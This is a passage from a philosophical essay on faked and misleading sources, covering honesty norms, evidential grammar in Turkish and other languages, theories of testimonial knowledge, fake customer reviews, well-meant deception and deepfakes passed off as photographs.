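The museum chatbot from the last section shows the difference. If it takes the opening hours from a web page several years old, and by luck they haven't changed, it doesn't know the hours, even if it can know other things. Stating them therefore breaks the norm even if it doesn't claim to have checked. If its stored information is reliable and current, only the claim to have checked breaks the norm.

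*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) discusses an example from Jennifer Lackey that challenges the knowledge norm. A creationist teacher doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because the scientific evidence supports it. She can't know something she doesn't believe, so she breaks the norm, yet she seems to be doing her job properly. Her pupils take her to be passing on what science has established, and she is. If she said the same sentences to a friend in private, she would mislead the friend by suggesting that she was giving her own opinion. What a statement conveys about its source therefore depends partly on the speaker's role.

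### Honesty as giving reasons for trust

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues base their account of honesty on such roles and purposes. An act is honest towards a person insofar as it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in achieving the purpose of whatever they are doing together, and dishonest insofar as it gives objective reasons for distrust. Objective reasons are those that a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would take into account when advising the person, whether or not the person is aware of them.

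Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that honesty in conversation amounts to following Grice's Cooperative Principle, so a speaker can be dishonest by deliberately breaking any of its maxims. Their example is a story about St Athanasius, whose persecutors met him rowing on a river and asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed past. His answer was true and he had excellent evidence for it, but it was less informative than the question required. He hid who was speaking, so this is a true statement with a misleading source. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues regard him as less dishonest than an outright liar, though they think the threat to his life would excuse him anyway. By the same reasoning, implying a false source would usually be less dishonest than stating one, but still dishonest.

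They add a fifth maxim, Consideration. Under this maxim, speakers should not say something if they have reason to believe that the listener, given what is at stake, would want better evidence than the speaker has before relying on it. Suppose Norma has read the weather report and reasonably believes that it won't rain. Bob is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, and asks her. Her belief is justified and she can act on it herself, but she knows that she is sometimes wrong and that Bob would want better evidence before risking his safety, so she shouldn't tell him flatly that it won't rain. She could if he were only wondering whether to take an umbrella on a short walk.

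Another of their examples is directly about sources. Orelia, a Greek general, consults her usual oracle before a battle and tells her king that they will win. If she knows that the king doesn't believe in oracles, she is not being fully honest, even though she believes the oracle herself. If they both believe in it, she is honest, even if the oracle is useless. She is also honest if the king has lost his faith in oracles without her knowing.

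The example matters most if Orelia doesn't mention the oracle. If she said "The oracle says that we will win," a sceptical king could ignore her. By leaving the oracle out, she gets him to rely on evidence that he would reject, and winning the battle would not make her report any more honest. This suggests testing for a hidden source by asking whether the hearer would still rely on the statement after learning what it was based on.

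The neighbour passes this test for the road, because the driver would be happy to rely on the council's website. Daisey passes it for the hexane poisoning, because Apple's report was better evidence than anything he could have seen in one meeting. Consideration therefore applies when a speaker conceals a weak source, but not when he replaces a good source with a more exciting one. The broader definition of honesty covers the second case, because a bystander who knew that Daisey had invented the meeting would warn his listeners not to rely on the other scenes he claimed to have witnessed.

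Whether someone is being dishonest can depend on the purpose of the conversation. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client is not being dishonest, because everyone understands that her role allows it. On this account, Daisey's appeal to the conventions of theatre was at least the right kind of defence, but it doesn't apply to his answers to the fact-checkers, who were plainly trying to find out what had happened.

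A single statement can also be honest towards one person and dishonest towards another. For example, Moritz tells his friends Kin and Bella that they will meet for climbing at 16:15. Kin knows that he means 16:30 and has named the earlier time only because Bella is always fifteen minutes late. Moritz is honest with Kin but not with Bella. Similarly, a director who uses a synthetic voice might be honest with a viewer he has told about it and dishonest with one he hasn't.

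I find one part of the account unstable.

If Orelia and the king share a false belief in oracles, her report counts as honest, because Nejati-Mehr and colleagues judge Consideration by what the speaker believes about the listener. Yet their general definition relies on a fully informed bystander, who would tell the king to ignore oracles. They could reply that the bystander would still advise him to trust Orelia's willingness to cooperate, though not her forecasts. But by that reasoning, a producer who sincerely but wrongly believes that viewers no longer care whether a voice is synthetic could also count as honest, however upset they were to find out.

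The account has a further complication for AI systems. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues distinguish trust from mere reliance, and think that trust makes sense only towards something that people can appropriately treat as a person. A system that is purely a tool could then be unreliable but not dishonest. Even if a chatbot is more than a tool, its role is unsettled, since people use the same system as a friend, a research assistant and a doctor. That makes it hard to tell what sources its statements imply. A receptionist who says "The museum opens at ten" suggests that she knows the current timetable. A chatbot's user may not know whether to expect a fresh search or older information from training, and so has little basis for the third step of the driver's reasoning.

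### Marking the source in grammar

Some languages have grammatical markers, called *evidentials*, that show the source of a statement. Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, reports that linguists have described them in more than a quarter of the world's languages. Tariana, spoken in northern Brazil, has five: one each for what the speaker saw, what he heard, smelt or felt, what he inferred from visible traces, what he assumed by reasoning, and what somebody told him. Mamaindê, another Brazilian language, separates second-hand from third-hand reports.

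Turkish has a simpler pair of past-tense endings, *-DI* and *-mIş* (the capitals stand for sounds that change to fit the word). In an example from *"They Say" Makes Good Liars* (Aydin, Arslan and colleagues, 2024), *Çocuk gitar çaldı* and *Çocuk gitar çalmış* both mean that the child played the guitar. The first ending indicates that the speaker saw it or knows it, and the second indicates that the speaker heard about it or inferred it.

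Aikhenvald stresses that evidentials have no direct connection with truth. She writes that a speaker can lie "by purposefully using the wrong marker of information source." Tanış Şapcı (2025), in *Evidentiality as a Deceptive Function*, describes two ways of doing this. One is to attach a false source to a true statement.

Whether that is strictly a lie depends on whether the marker is part of what the speaker says. In Grice's example, someone who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" indicates that the man's courage follows from his nationality. The ordinary meaning of "therefore" conveys this, but Grice denies that the speaker has strictly said it, or that the sentence would be false if the courage didn't follow. Evidentials may work similarly. A speaker who uses the wrong one would then misrepresent his source without saying anything false, and on the usual definition he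 would not be lying. His excuse would still be weaker than that of the neighbour in the wet coat, because the hearer would have got the false source from the meaning of his words rather than from a guess about where he had been.

The Turkish *-DI* is an imperfect example because it can mean "I know it" as well as "I saw it," so someone who has read a reliable notice can arguably use it without misrepresenting anything. Using *-mIş* for something one saw is a clearer misuse, and it may be tempting because presenting an event as hearsay lets the speaker avoid responsibility for the claim. A witness who says "I heard that they had a fight" when she watched it has faked a weaker source than the one she had.

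In Tariana, too, a mismatch between the marker and the speaker's actual source is not always misuse. A man who had seen a payment arrive in his bank account told Aikhenvald about it with the marker for inference, because she had not seen the account herself. Speakers can also use the visual marker for things that people learn through supernatural powers. We cannot tell whether a speaker has made a false claim about their source without knowing what the marker conveys to the people who use it, which may be more than how the speaker found out.

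### Turkish speakers as liars and as readers

Aydin and colleagues tested whether Turkish speakers exploit these endings when they lie. They gave 51 university students twelve very short stories, some as silent animations and some as audio recordings. In one, Zeynep pours herself some juice, drinks it, tears a photograph in two and throws the pieces away. The students then wrote about it as if telling her partner. They had to describe some stories as accurately as possible and lie about others by changing at least three of the character's actions.

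| Average per retelling | Watched, truth | Watched, lie | Heard, truth | Heard, lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 21.33 | 33.08 | 18.93 | 28.58 |
| Finite verbs | 3.45 | 4.78 | 3.08 | 4.20 |
| *-DI* (direct) | 2.72 | 3.95 | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| *-mIş* (indirect) | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

Students used significantly more direct endings in their lies when they had watched a story, but the difference was small and not significant when they had only heard it (*p* = .73). The second result is more relevant to faked sources, because only students who had not seen the events could use *-DI* to pretend that they had.

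Even the increase for watched stories may have little to do with sources, because the lies were much longer and so had more verbs to put endings on. Dividing the average number of direct endings by the average number of finite verbs gives about 79% for true accounts of watched stories and 83% for lies. For heard stories, it gives about 43% for true accounts and 38% for lies. The students were also told to change the content, so the experiment did not test what happens when someone tells a true story and fakes only the source.

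Students who had heard a story and were trying to retell it accurately never used *-mIş*, the ending for hearsay. They used the present tense or *-DI* instead. Tanış Şapcı suggests that they may have treated the recording as a reliable first-hand source, like a news report, and that *-DI* may be the default past tense. Either way, the direct ending *-DI* in this experiment is poor evidence that the writer was pretending to have seen something.

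Her thesis extends the design to 217 speakers of English, French, Turkish and Japanese, apparently including the same Turkish students. She finds more direct evidentials in lies in both Turkish and Japanese, and no sign that the effect depends on whether people watched or heard the story. But these are again raw counts from longer texts. In Japanese, the direct form is a verb with no evidential marker, so the count of direct evidentials almost exactly matches the count of past-tense verbs. She also reports fewer direct endings in Turkish for watched stories than for heard ones, although the thesis's own averages show the opposite. English speakers, who need separate words to indicate their source, used expressions such as "I saw" less often when lying about a story they had watched. Together, these results are weak evidence that liars invent better sources.

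*Eyes do not lie but words do* (Arslan, Tunalı and colleagues, 2024) provides somewhat better evidence that readers care about the endings. The study tracked the eye movements of 40 native Turkish speakers as they read sentences whose verb endings either fitted the given source or didn't. After each sentence, the readers judged whether it was deceptive. They tended to judge the mismatched sentences untruthful, and they looked longer at the verb. However, these readers had been told the real source and asked to look for deception, whereas a hearer in ordinary life usually knows the source only from what the speaker says. The judgment "untruthful" also doesn't show whether the reader doubted the event or only the speaker's account of how he knew about it.

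The readers also judged sentences with the indirect ending to be lies more often than sentences with the direct one. Similarly, in a Japanese study that Aydin and colleagues describe, 98% of adults preferred to believe direct statements over indirect ones about where an object was hidden. People may therefore believe speakers less when they honestly mark something as hearsay, which gives speakers a motive to claim a better source even when what they heard is true.

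## Why the source matters to knowledge when the content is true

When a speaker passes off hearsay as something he saw, his hearers may believe something true more firmly than they otherwise would. Whether this benefits them depends on why a speaker's word is a reason to believe what he says, which philosophers explain in two main ways.

### Evidence and assurance

On the evidence account, a hearer treats a speaker's statement much as she would treat a barometer reading. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a friend says he got a puppy. The hearer hears him say so, remembers that he is usually right about such things, and infers that he probably has a puppy. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces learning from testimony to perception, memory and inference.

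A faked source undermines reasoning that relies on who the speaker is. Suppose a patient reads the correct dose of a medicine in a leaflet signed by a nurse who doesn't exist. He reasons that nurses are usually right about doses, so this dose is probably right. Nurses are usually right, but no nurse wrote the leaflet, so their reliability isn't evidence for what it says. His conclusion is true, but he lacks the evidence he thinks he has.

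Non-reductionists think people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it, so the patient needs no opinion about how reliable nurses are. The false signature can still matter, because whoever added it may be hiding a reason for doubt, for example that the leaflet's real author sells the medicine.

The assurance account starts by distinguishing giving someone your word from giving them evidence. In Kant's example, a man who packs a suitcase in front of you gives you evidence that he is leaving, but doesn't invite you to believe it. If he says "I am leaving town", he invites you to believe it and takes responsibility for its truth. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that this invitation is what makes telling special. If a woman tells a man who needs the time that it is noon, and he gives her word no weight, he slights her. He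 doesn't slight her if he has just seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, or if he only overhears her telling someone else. On Hinchman's analysis, she tells him that it is noon when he recognises that she intends this very recognition to give him a reason to believe it.

Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) similarly holds that a speaker makes his statement a reason for belief by openly taking responsibility for its truth. Townsend's *Trust and commitment in collective testimony* (2020) quotes Moran's remark that the speaker gives his audience "a right of complaint" if the claim is false. It also quotes Benjamin McMyler, who adds that hearers may pass challenges back to the speaker. For example, if a driver's neighbour told her that the road is closed and her passenger doubts it, she can tell him to ask the neighbour.

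When the source is faked, the reader has nobody who will answer for the content. The reader of Lynch's forged love letter thinks Guinevere has given him her word. If a friend doubts the letter, he will send the friend to a woman who never wrote to him. The forger hasn't given his own word in any way the reader could use, because he wrote in her name. Since the letter is true, the reader can't complain of a false claim about her feelings, but he still has nobody to vouch for it.

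Sometimes the speaker is real and fakes only how he knows. Mike Daisey could be called to account, and Ira Glass did so on air, but Daisey couldn't back up his claim to have met poisoned workers, which he had offered as his reason. In a review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Peter Graham explains that Moran recognises two kinds of sincerity. A speaker can believe what he says, and he can have the justification he presents himself as having. Daisey believed what he said about the hexane but lacked the justification he claimed to have.

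### Does the missing assurance affect knowledge?

Jennifer Lackey's eavesdropper case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is a serious problem for the assurance account. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn secretly listens. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend gave the assurance only to you, yet your belief seems no better supported than Evelyn's. If so, the assurance adds nothing to anyone's knowledge, and someone who receives a message sent under a false name loses only the right to complain.

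On Graham's reading, Moran's own version avoids much of this problem because Moran thinks Evelyn gets the same reason to believe as you do. Graham compares this to a speed limit. Only the police can enforce it, but every driver can expect most other drivers not to exceed it by much, because the police might stop them. In the same way, anyone who knows that a speaker will have to answer for a false statement has a reason to think he took care over it. A forger who signs somebody else's name doesn't make himself answerable in this way. His reader therefore lacks that evidence as well as a person who answers for the statement, so the two accounts largely agree about what the reader has lost.

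The evidence and assurance accounts differ when the real source is better than the fake one. Suppose a toxicologist writes accurate advice about pesticides and signs it as an invented farmer, because she thinks farmers will listen to another farmer. On the evidence account, the readers are lucky, since the advice is more reliable than they think. On the assurance account, they still have nobody to go back to and ask whether it applies to their own fields.

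Moran also argues against the evidence account by comparing speech to planted evidence. A detective who learns that someone left a footprint to make her believe something will usually stop treating it as evidence. Speakers always intend to influence what people believe, so if their words were merely evidence, Moran argues, hearers should distrust all of them. Graham replies that people can also plant good evidence for our benefit, as when a walker piles up stones to mark a safe path. Graham's reply seems right, but it makes the source more important. If the quality of planted evidence depends on who planted it and why, a hearer needs to know both, and a faked source misleads her about at least one of them.

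The hearer also has some responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* reports Sanford Goldberg's view that someone who passes responsibility to a speaker may still have a duty to choose the speaker well, as a client should choose a suitable lawyer even though the lawyer knows more law. The patient who looks for a nurse's signature is trying to do this, but if the signature is forged, he can choose carefully and still rely on a stranger.

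### Does the reader of the letter know?

Philosophers once commonly held that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper convinced most of them that this is not enough, because a justified belief can be true by luck. For example, Alyce put a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden. (This Evelyn is not the eavesdropper.) Seeing it gave Evelyn good reason to believe that there was a rabbit in the garden, but she was right only because of a real rabbit she hadn't seen. Most philosophers would therefore say that she didn't know there was a rabbit there.

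The reader of the love letter seems to be in the same position. He reasons that Guinevere wrote the letter, that people who write such letters usually mean them, and that she therefore loves him. His first premise is false, and his conclusion is true for reasons unrelated to it. If the forger is a prankster who sends the same letter to everyone at court, the reader clearly doesn't know that she loves him.

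The simple rule that nobody can know something by inferring it from a falsehood would explain this result. It would also mean that a faked source could never give anyone knowledge, at least when the hearer's reasoning relies on the false belief about the source. But according to *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma*, the rule doesn't explain all Gettier cases, since some involve no false premise, and several philosophers also think that people can gain knowledge from falsehood.

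*Knowledge Despite Falsehood* (Montminy, 2014) discusses an example from Peter Klein that involves a mistake about a source. A man remembers his secretary telling him on Friday that he has an appointment on Monday. He does have one, but she told him on Thursday. He inferred a truth from a falsehood, and it would be absurd to say that he doesn't know about his appointment. In a similar case from Ted Warfield, someone reads 2:58 on his watch and concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. The watch is two minutes fast, but he still knows that he isn't late.

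Montminy accepts that these people know, but he denies that the falsehood gives them their knowledge. The man with the appointment is also ready to believe that his secretary told him about it on some day, which is true and is all he needs. Montminy's test is whether the man would still have good reason to believe in the appointment if he learned that the conversation wasn't on Friday. Normally he would, because people who misremember a conversation like this are most likely to be wrong about the day. Montminy says that if the man had no reason to think the day was the most likely mistake, he wouldn't know about the appointment.

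Klein is more permissive. According to *Epistemically Useful Falsehoods*, he thinks a conclusion can be justified if the reasoning behind it is close enough to reasoning that uses only truths, although relying on a falsehood is still a defect. Luzzi (2019), in *Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood*, also defends Warfield's cases against Montminy. Klein and Montminy agree that a person can know something after reasoning from a false belief about where it came from, and for faked sources this agreement matters more than the dispute.

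Montminy's test gives sensible results for several of our cases. Suppose the neighbour lies about having seen the closed road. If the driver learned only that he hadn't been there, she would assume that he had read or heard about the closure, and she would still have good reason to take another route. She therefore plausibly knows that the road is closed. The letter gives its reader no reason to think that Guinevere loves him if she didn't write it, so he doesn't know that she does unless he has other evidence. Daisey's listeners who had read about the poisonings in a newspaper already knew that they had happened, and his false story didn't change that. Those who relied entirely on the invented meeting believed a truth without knowing it, until Glass told them about Apple's own report.

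Whether a patient can learn the right dose from a leaflet credited to an invented nurse depends on how reliable the leaflet's real source is. If a hospital's pharmacists check every leaflet, and the hospital adds the nurse's name only to seem friendly, a patient who found out could still rely on the hospital, so he probably knows the dose. Lackey's case of the creationist teacher supports this, since her pupils can come to know what she teaches. But if an anonymous stranger invented the nurse and copied the right dose by luck, the patient doesn't know it.

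However, the test needs care here, because a faked source isn't an honest mistake like the one about Friday. If the driver learns only that her neighbour didn't see the road, she keeps her belief that it is closed. If she learns that he *lied* about seeing it, she may reasonably wonder whether he also invented the closure. If she then learns that the council's website confirms it, her belief is restored. To use the test, we have to decide which of these truths she learns. I doubt there is a precise answer, but the more a hearer depends on the speaker's honesty, the more likely a lie about the source is to deprive her of knowledge.

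The hardest case is a well-informed forger. Suppose Guinevere's closest friend wrote the letter, and would never have done so unless Guinevere was in love with its reader. Graham argues in *Testimonial Knowledge* (2016) that hearers rely on the channel through which information reaches them to connect their beliefs with the truth. The friend's letter is a good channel, so a view like Graham's gives some support to the claim that the reader knows Guinevere loves him. But he would have believed a prankster's letter just as readily. If pranksters are common at court, it was luck that he got the friend's letter rather than one of theirs.

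In an example of Goldberg's, as described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Anti-Individualism*, a man looks for information in a room full of liars and happens to ask the one reliable person there. She tells him the truth, but he would have believed any of the others, so his belief is true by luck and isn't knowledge. Some philosophers are unsure about such cases. If Goldberg is right, though, a website crowded with invented customers can prevent visitors from gaining knowledge from a real customer's honest account of a purchase, even though neither the content nor the source of that account is false.

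### Five reports by one author

Fake sources can mislead people even when most of the messages are true, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a shopper wonders whether a certain make of bicycle helmet cracks in cold weather. Before reading any reviews, she puts the odds that it does at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She thinks a customer is three times as likely to report a crack if the helmets have this fault, so each independent report multiplies the odds by 3.

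| Independent reports | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 4 | 81 to 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 98% |

The shopper finds five reports under five names and becomes 98% sure that the helmets crack. But one author wrote all five. Once he had decided to make the claim, he would have posted it five times whether or not it was true, so the last four reports are equally likely either way and don't change the odds. On her own assumptions, she should be only 43% sure.

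The author may be a better judge of helmets than an ordinary customer. Suppose he makes 100 claims like this about different products, always under five invented names, and 80 of them are true. A reader who knew his record would be 80% sure of each claim. His word would raise the odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, which multiplies them by 16, while an ordinary customer's report multiplies them by 3. But readers who think they have five independent reports are 98% sure each time, so they expect about 2 false claims in the 100 when there are 20.

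The author misled readers about how much to rely on any of the 100 claims, even though the 80 true ones gave nobody a false belief about the product. This harms readers when they act on the claims. Suppose that acting on a true claim saves a reader £1 and acting on a false one costs her £20. At 98% confidence, acting every time seems worthwhile, and she would expect to come out about £66 ahead over 100 claims. She actually saves £80 on the true claims and loses £400 on the false ones, which leaves her £320 behind. If she had known that the reports deserved only 80% confidence, she would not have acted on them.

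A single true message is weak evidence of whether the practice behind it is sound. A practice that deserved 98% confidence would produce a true message 98% of the time, and the author's practice does so 80% of the time, so one true message barely helps a reader tell which practice produced it. A false message would be much more informative, because the author's practice produces false messages ten times as often.

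Joshua Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* applies Goldberg's later work to recordings. It explains that, on Goldberg's view, people who trust a thermometer also rely on the practices of those who design, make and maintain it. If those practices don't meet the right standards, a belief formed from the thermometer is unjustified even if it is true. Customer reviews also depend on a practice, in which one name is supposed to mean one customer. Habgood-Coote thinks people can still get some justification from a practice whose rules are sometimes broken, so a few fake reviews needn't make the rest worthless.

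Reports can also fail to be independent when nobody has faked anything. If five newspapers rewrite the same agency story, a careless reader may count it five times, but readers can correct for this if each paper names the agency. The fake names on the helmet reviews make that correction impossible for anyone who believes they are real.

A fake source doesn't necessarily make readers overconfident. If the author were right 99 times out of 100, his readers would expect about 2 errors in 100 claims and get 1. A defender could fairly say that they lost nothing on those claims. But the five invented names look the same whether the author is right 99 times or 80, and his readers can't find out which without learning that he is one person.

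### When a fake brings people to the truth

Some defenders of faked sources would go further and say that faking a source can do good. Imagine that a laboratory finds lead in a village's wells. The villagers distrust the council and ignore its warning. A council officer then posts online as Tom, a local farmer who says he had his own well tested and found lead in it. The villagers believe Tom and stop drinking the water, which makes their children safer. They now accept an important truth that they would otherwise have rejected.

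The villagers are better off avoiding lead, even if their beliefs about the wells aren't properly justified. But one weakness in the case for Tom is that the officer has to rely on his own belief that the council is right, and that belief may be false. Whoever wrote the helmet reviews presumably believed all 100 claims, including the 20 false ones. If the council has been wrong about the wells before, the villagers' distrust may be a reasonable response to its record, and inventing Tom bypasses that distrust without addressing the reasons for it.

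The invented details can also mislead people about the danger the officer wants to warn them of. Readers will want to know where Tom's well is. If the officer places it at the north end of the village, families at the south end may decide that their wells are safe.

If somebody asks Tom which laboratory he used, the officer must either stop replying or invent more, as Daisey did when he gave the fact-checkers a false name for his interpreter. If the villagers discover that Tom doesn't exist, they lose their reason for believing there is lead in the wells. They may also conclude that there never was any lead, since a council with a real test result would have relied on it. This would be an understandable mistake, and some of them might go back to the wells. The next farmer who really finds lead will have a harder time convincing anyone. After Daisey's story collapsed, Glass had to explain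 to listeners which of its claims about Apple were true.

The deception might never be discovered, and a well-kept secret might do more good than harm. The officer would still need to show that he couldn't have got the benefit honestly, and usually he could. He could ask a real farmer to have a well tested, pay for the test, and let the villagers choose the laboratory. That would take longer than writing a post, but it would give them evidence they could check and a neighbour who could answer their questions. Daisey had an even easier option. He could have cited Apple's own report, which would have given his listeners better grounds for belief than an invented scene.

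In an emergency there may be no time for any of this. Suppose gas is leaking into a building, the residents won't listen to officials, and the officer gets them out by phoning them and pretending to be a neighbour who can smell it. Most people would forgive him, much as they forgive St Athanasius for misleading his pursuers. The officer has still deceived the residents about who was calling and how he knew. Once they are outside, he can tell them who he is and show them the reading on the gas meter.

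## Re-creations passed off as recordings

A gas meter's reading can persuade residents who distrust the officer holding it, because the meter responds to gas and not to his beliefs. Photographs and sound recordings are valuable for much the same reason. A generated picture of a real event may look like a photograph and get every visible detail right, but the event didn't produce it. Someone who presents it as a photograph deceives viewers about its source, although it isn't obvious which altered pictures and voices this covers or who is to blame for them.

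### What a camera adds

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, describes a painting she saw in a Berlin museum. It showed a ruined temple at Agrigento in Sicily, which she had visited, and something about the painting looked wrong to her. She later learned from a photograph that the painter, Leo von Klenze, had rearranged the temple and the city to improve the composition. Nobody at Agrigento can see them from the angle he painted.

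The photograph could show Klenze's mistakes because its features depend on what was in front of the camera. The philosopher Catharine Abell gives the example of a mountain. If the mountain had been a different shape, a photograph of it would have looked different too. The same may be true of a careful drawing, but only because the artist noticed the shape and chose to copy it. If she draws from memory and wrongly remembers snow on the summit, her drawing will show snow, whereas a photographer with the same false belief will still get a picture of bare rock.

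Photographs also record things that nobody noticed at the time, such as the "stray chickens, facial warts, clutters of dirty dishes" that Walton (1984) mentions in *Transparent Pictures*. He mainly claims that photographs are *transparent*, meaning we literally see things through them. On this view, a woman who looks at an old photograph of her great-grandmother sees her great-grandmother, much as an astronomer sees Saturn through a telescope. Cohen and Meskin set out his reasons in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*. In a photograph, as in ordinary sight, what we see depends on the scene, without anyone's beliefs or intentions coming in between. In both, we confuse things that really look alike, whereas a hasty reader of a written description might confuse a cow with a crow because the words look alike.

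Cohen and Meskin think Walton goes too far. A mirror shows us where an object is in relation to us, but a photograph doesn't. If you carry a photograph of your grandmother across the room, her direction from you changes but the picture stays the same. They conclude that you aren't literally seeing her.

Information, in their sense, is a link that makes one thing more likely given another, whatever anyone believes. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it is in, because it would have read differently if the room had been warmer. The room next door may also be at 72°F, but the thermometer carries no information about that room unless heat passes between the rooms. A photograph likewise carries information about how a scene looked, which is enough to explain how it could settle Rini's question, even if she didn't literally see the temple through it.

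### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini argues that recordings are an "epistemic backstop" that helps keep testimony honest. Sometimes they correct false statements. In 1974 President Nixon spent months denying that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

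The possibility of a recording also makes people more careful about what they say, and Rini considers this effect more important. In 2017 President Trump hinted that he might have tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had fired. No tapes appeared. She thinks the episode reminded people that Comey had a strong reason to tell the truth, since he must have known a tape might exist.

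Her main worry about deepfakes is that recordings could stop serving as a check on testimony, not that people will believe the fakes. A politician caught on tape can now say that the tape is fake, and after enough public disputes of this kind, viewers may treat every recording as just more testimony.

A faked recording can't confirm the account it was made from, even when that account is true. Suppose a witness correctly reports that a police van hit a cyclist, and her friend generates a clip from her account and posts it as phone footage. The clip would show a collision whether or not she remembered correctly. Viewers who take it as confirmation are counting one report twice, like a shopper who counts five reviews by one author as five separate reports.

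In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis (2020) argues that fakes reduce the information that videos carry. He uses Brian Skyrms's account of information, which Cavedon-Taylor explains in *Deepfakes*. On this account, a signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more likely when that thing is true than when it is false, and a bigger difference means more information. For example, a coral snake's stripes carry the information that it is venomous, but they carry less of it if harmless king snakes with similar stripes become more common.

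To see how large the effect could be, suppose a video seems to show a mayor taking a bribe. Before watching it, a viewer thinks there is a 5% chance that she took one (odds of 1 to 19).

| | Fakes are rare | Fakes are common |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a video appears if she took the bribe | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that it appears if she didn't | 0.1% | 2% |
| Number by which the video multiplies the odds | 200 | 10 |
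| Probability that she took the bribe, given the video | 91% | 34% |

When fakes are common, even a genuine video gives the viewer much less reason to believe that the mayor took the bribe.

This argument applies less easily to someone who fakes footage only of real events. The loss comes from videos of things that didn't happen, so a forger who never makes any doesn't add to it. But she has to know which events are real, and like the author of the helmet reviews, she will sometimes be wrong. Her viewers don't know they are relying on her judgment because they think they are watching camera footage.

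### Trust in the people behind the camera

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote doubts that recordings were ever as independent of human honesty as Rini suggests. On this view, viewers have always relied on the people who make, edit and publish pictures to follow certain rules, and for long periods those people didn't.

The portrait photographer Eugène Appert is an early example. The Paris Commune was a revolutionary government that briefly held the city in 1871. After it fell that year, Appert sold pictures of killings by its supporters, the Communards. The title of one, showing the massacre of the Dominicans of Arcueil, gives the time as half past four on 25 May. The massacre was real, but the picture was a montage. Appert photographed the streets afterwards, posed actors separately, replaced the actors' heads with those of Communards and painted over the joins. He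 then added dates and names and presented the results as genuine photographs. In the 1930s a historian still took them for real photographs of staged events.

Newspapers altered pictures so routinely that one photography editor wrote in 1898, "Everybody 'fakes'." In 1902 a speaker told the Photographers' Association of America that he admired "legitimate faking," because it could reach a spiritual truth that literal pictures missed. His view is close to the idea that a re-creation is honest if its message is true. News photographers came to reject this idea and built a professional identity around recording facts, and "faker" became an insult. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who thinks people still trust photographs despite digital editing because serious photographic professions condemn and punish manipulation.

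Trust in recordings has recovered from widespread faking once before, which is a good answer to the prediction that fakes will destroy it entirely. Habgood-Coote also argued in 2023 that most deepfakes looked clumsy and that good ones took considerable skill to make, but that part of the case is now out of date. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in three European countries in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, and more than 80% of the AI content found in the study was photorealistic.

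The camera's link to the event also still matters under this reply, because the photographers' rules largely serve to protect that link. Richard Moran, whom Cavedon-Taylor quotes, points out that a photograph keeps its value as evidence even if we learn that the photographer isn't offering it as a true record. A snapshot taken as a joke can still show who was in the park. A generated picture of the park is no evidence at all unless someone vouches for it. Social rules give viewers good reason to believe that a picture has a link to the event, and someone who passes off a generated picture as a recording takes advantage of this.

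### What a false photograph hides

The case for calling such a picture deceptive runs as follows.

1. Someone who shows a picture as a photograph conveys that a camera was there and that the event determined what the picture shows.
2. In a generated picture, the maker's beliefs and the images that the AI model learned from determine what it shows.
3. So someone who knows that a picture is generated, and gets viewers to take it for a photograph, deceives them about its link to the event, even if every visible detail is accurate.

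Crippen (2023), in *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes*, reports a simple experiment in which participants looked at two paintings of Jesus and two film stills of actors playing him. They identified the men in the paintings as Jesus without hesitation, but mostly tried to name the actors in the stills. This suggests that people take a photograph to show whoever stood in front of the camera, although film stills may just make people think about actors.

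A generated picture can match an event that had no direct influence on it. If its maker has studied the event, some information does reach the picture, but only through her beliefs, as it would in a drawing. The model fills in whatever she didn't specify. Nobody chose these details, so they can look like Walton's stray chickens, but the event had no influence on them.

Even if all the details in a re-creation are right, viewers lose the ability to use it to answer questions that its maker never considered. Suppose an engineer enlarges a picture of a collapsed bridge to see whether the bolts had rusted. She can find out from a sharp enough photograph. A generated picture will also show bolts in some condition, but if its maker knew nothing about them, it can be right only by luck.

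### Four harder cases

Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, discuss a possible re-enactment of President William Taft standing up to stretch at a baseball game in 1910, supposedly the origin of the seventh-inning stretch. They know of no footage of the event, but a film-maker could put Taft's face on an actor. Viewers who mistook the result for archive film would falsely believe that someone had filmed him, and would probably also have false beliefs about how he stood and who was next to him. A clear on-screen label would correct the belief about filming, but a careful one would also show which details came from historical records and which the director made up.

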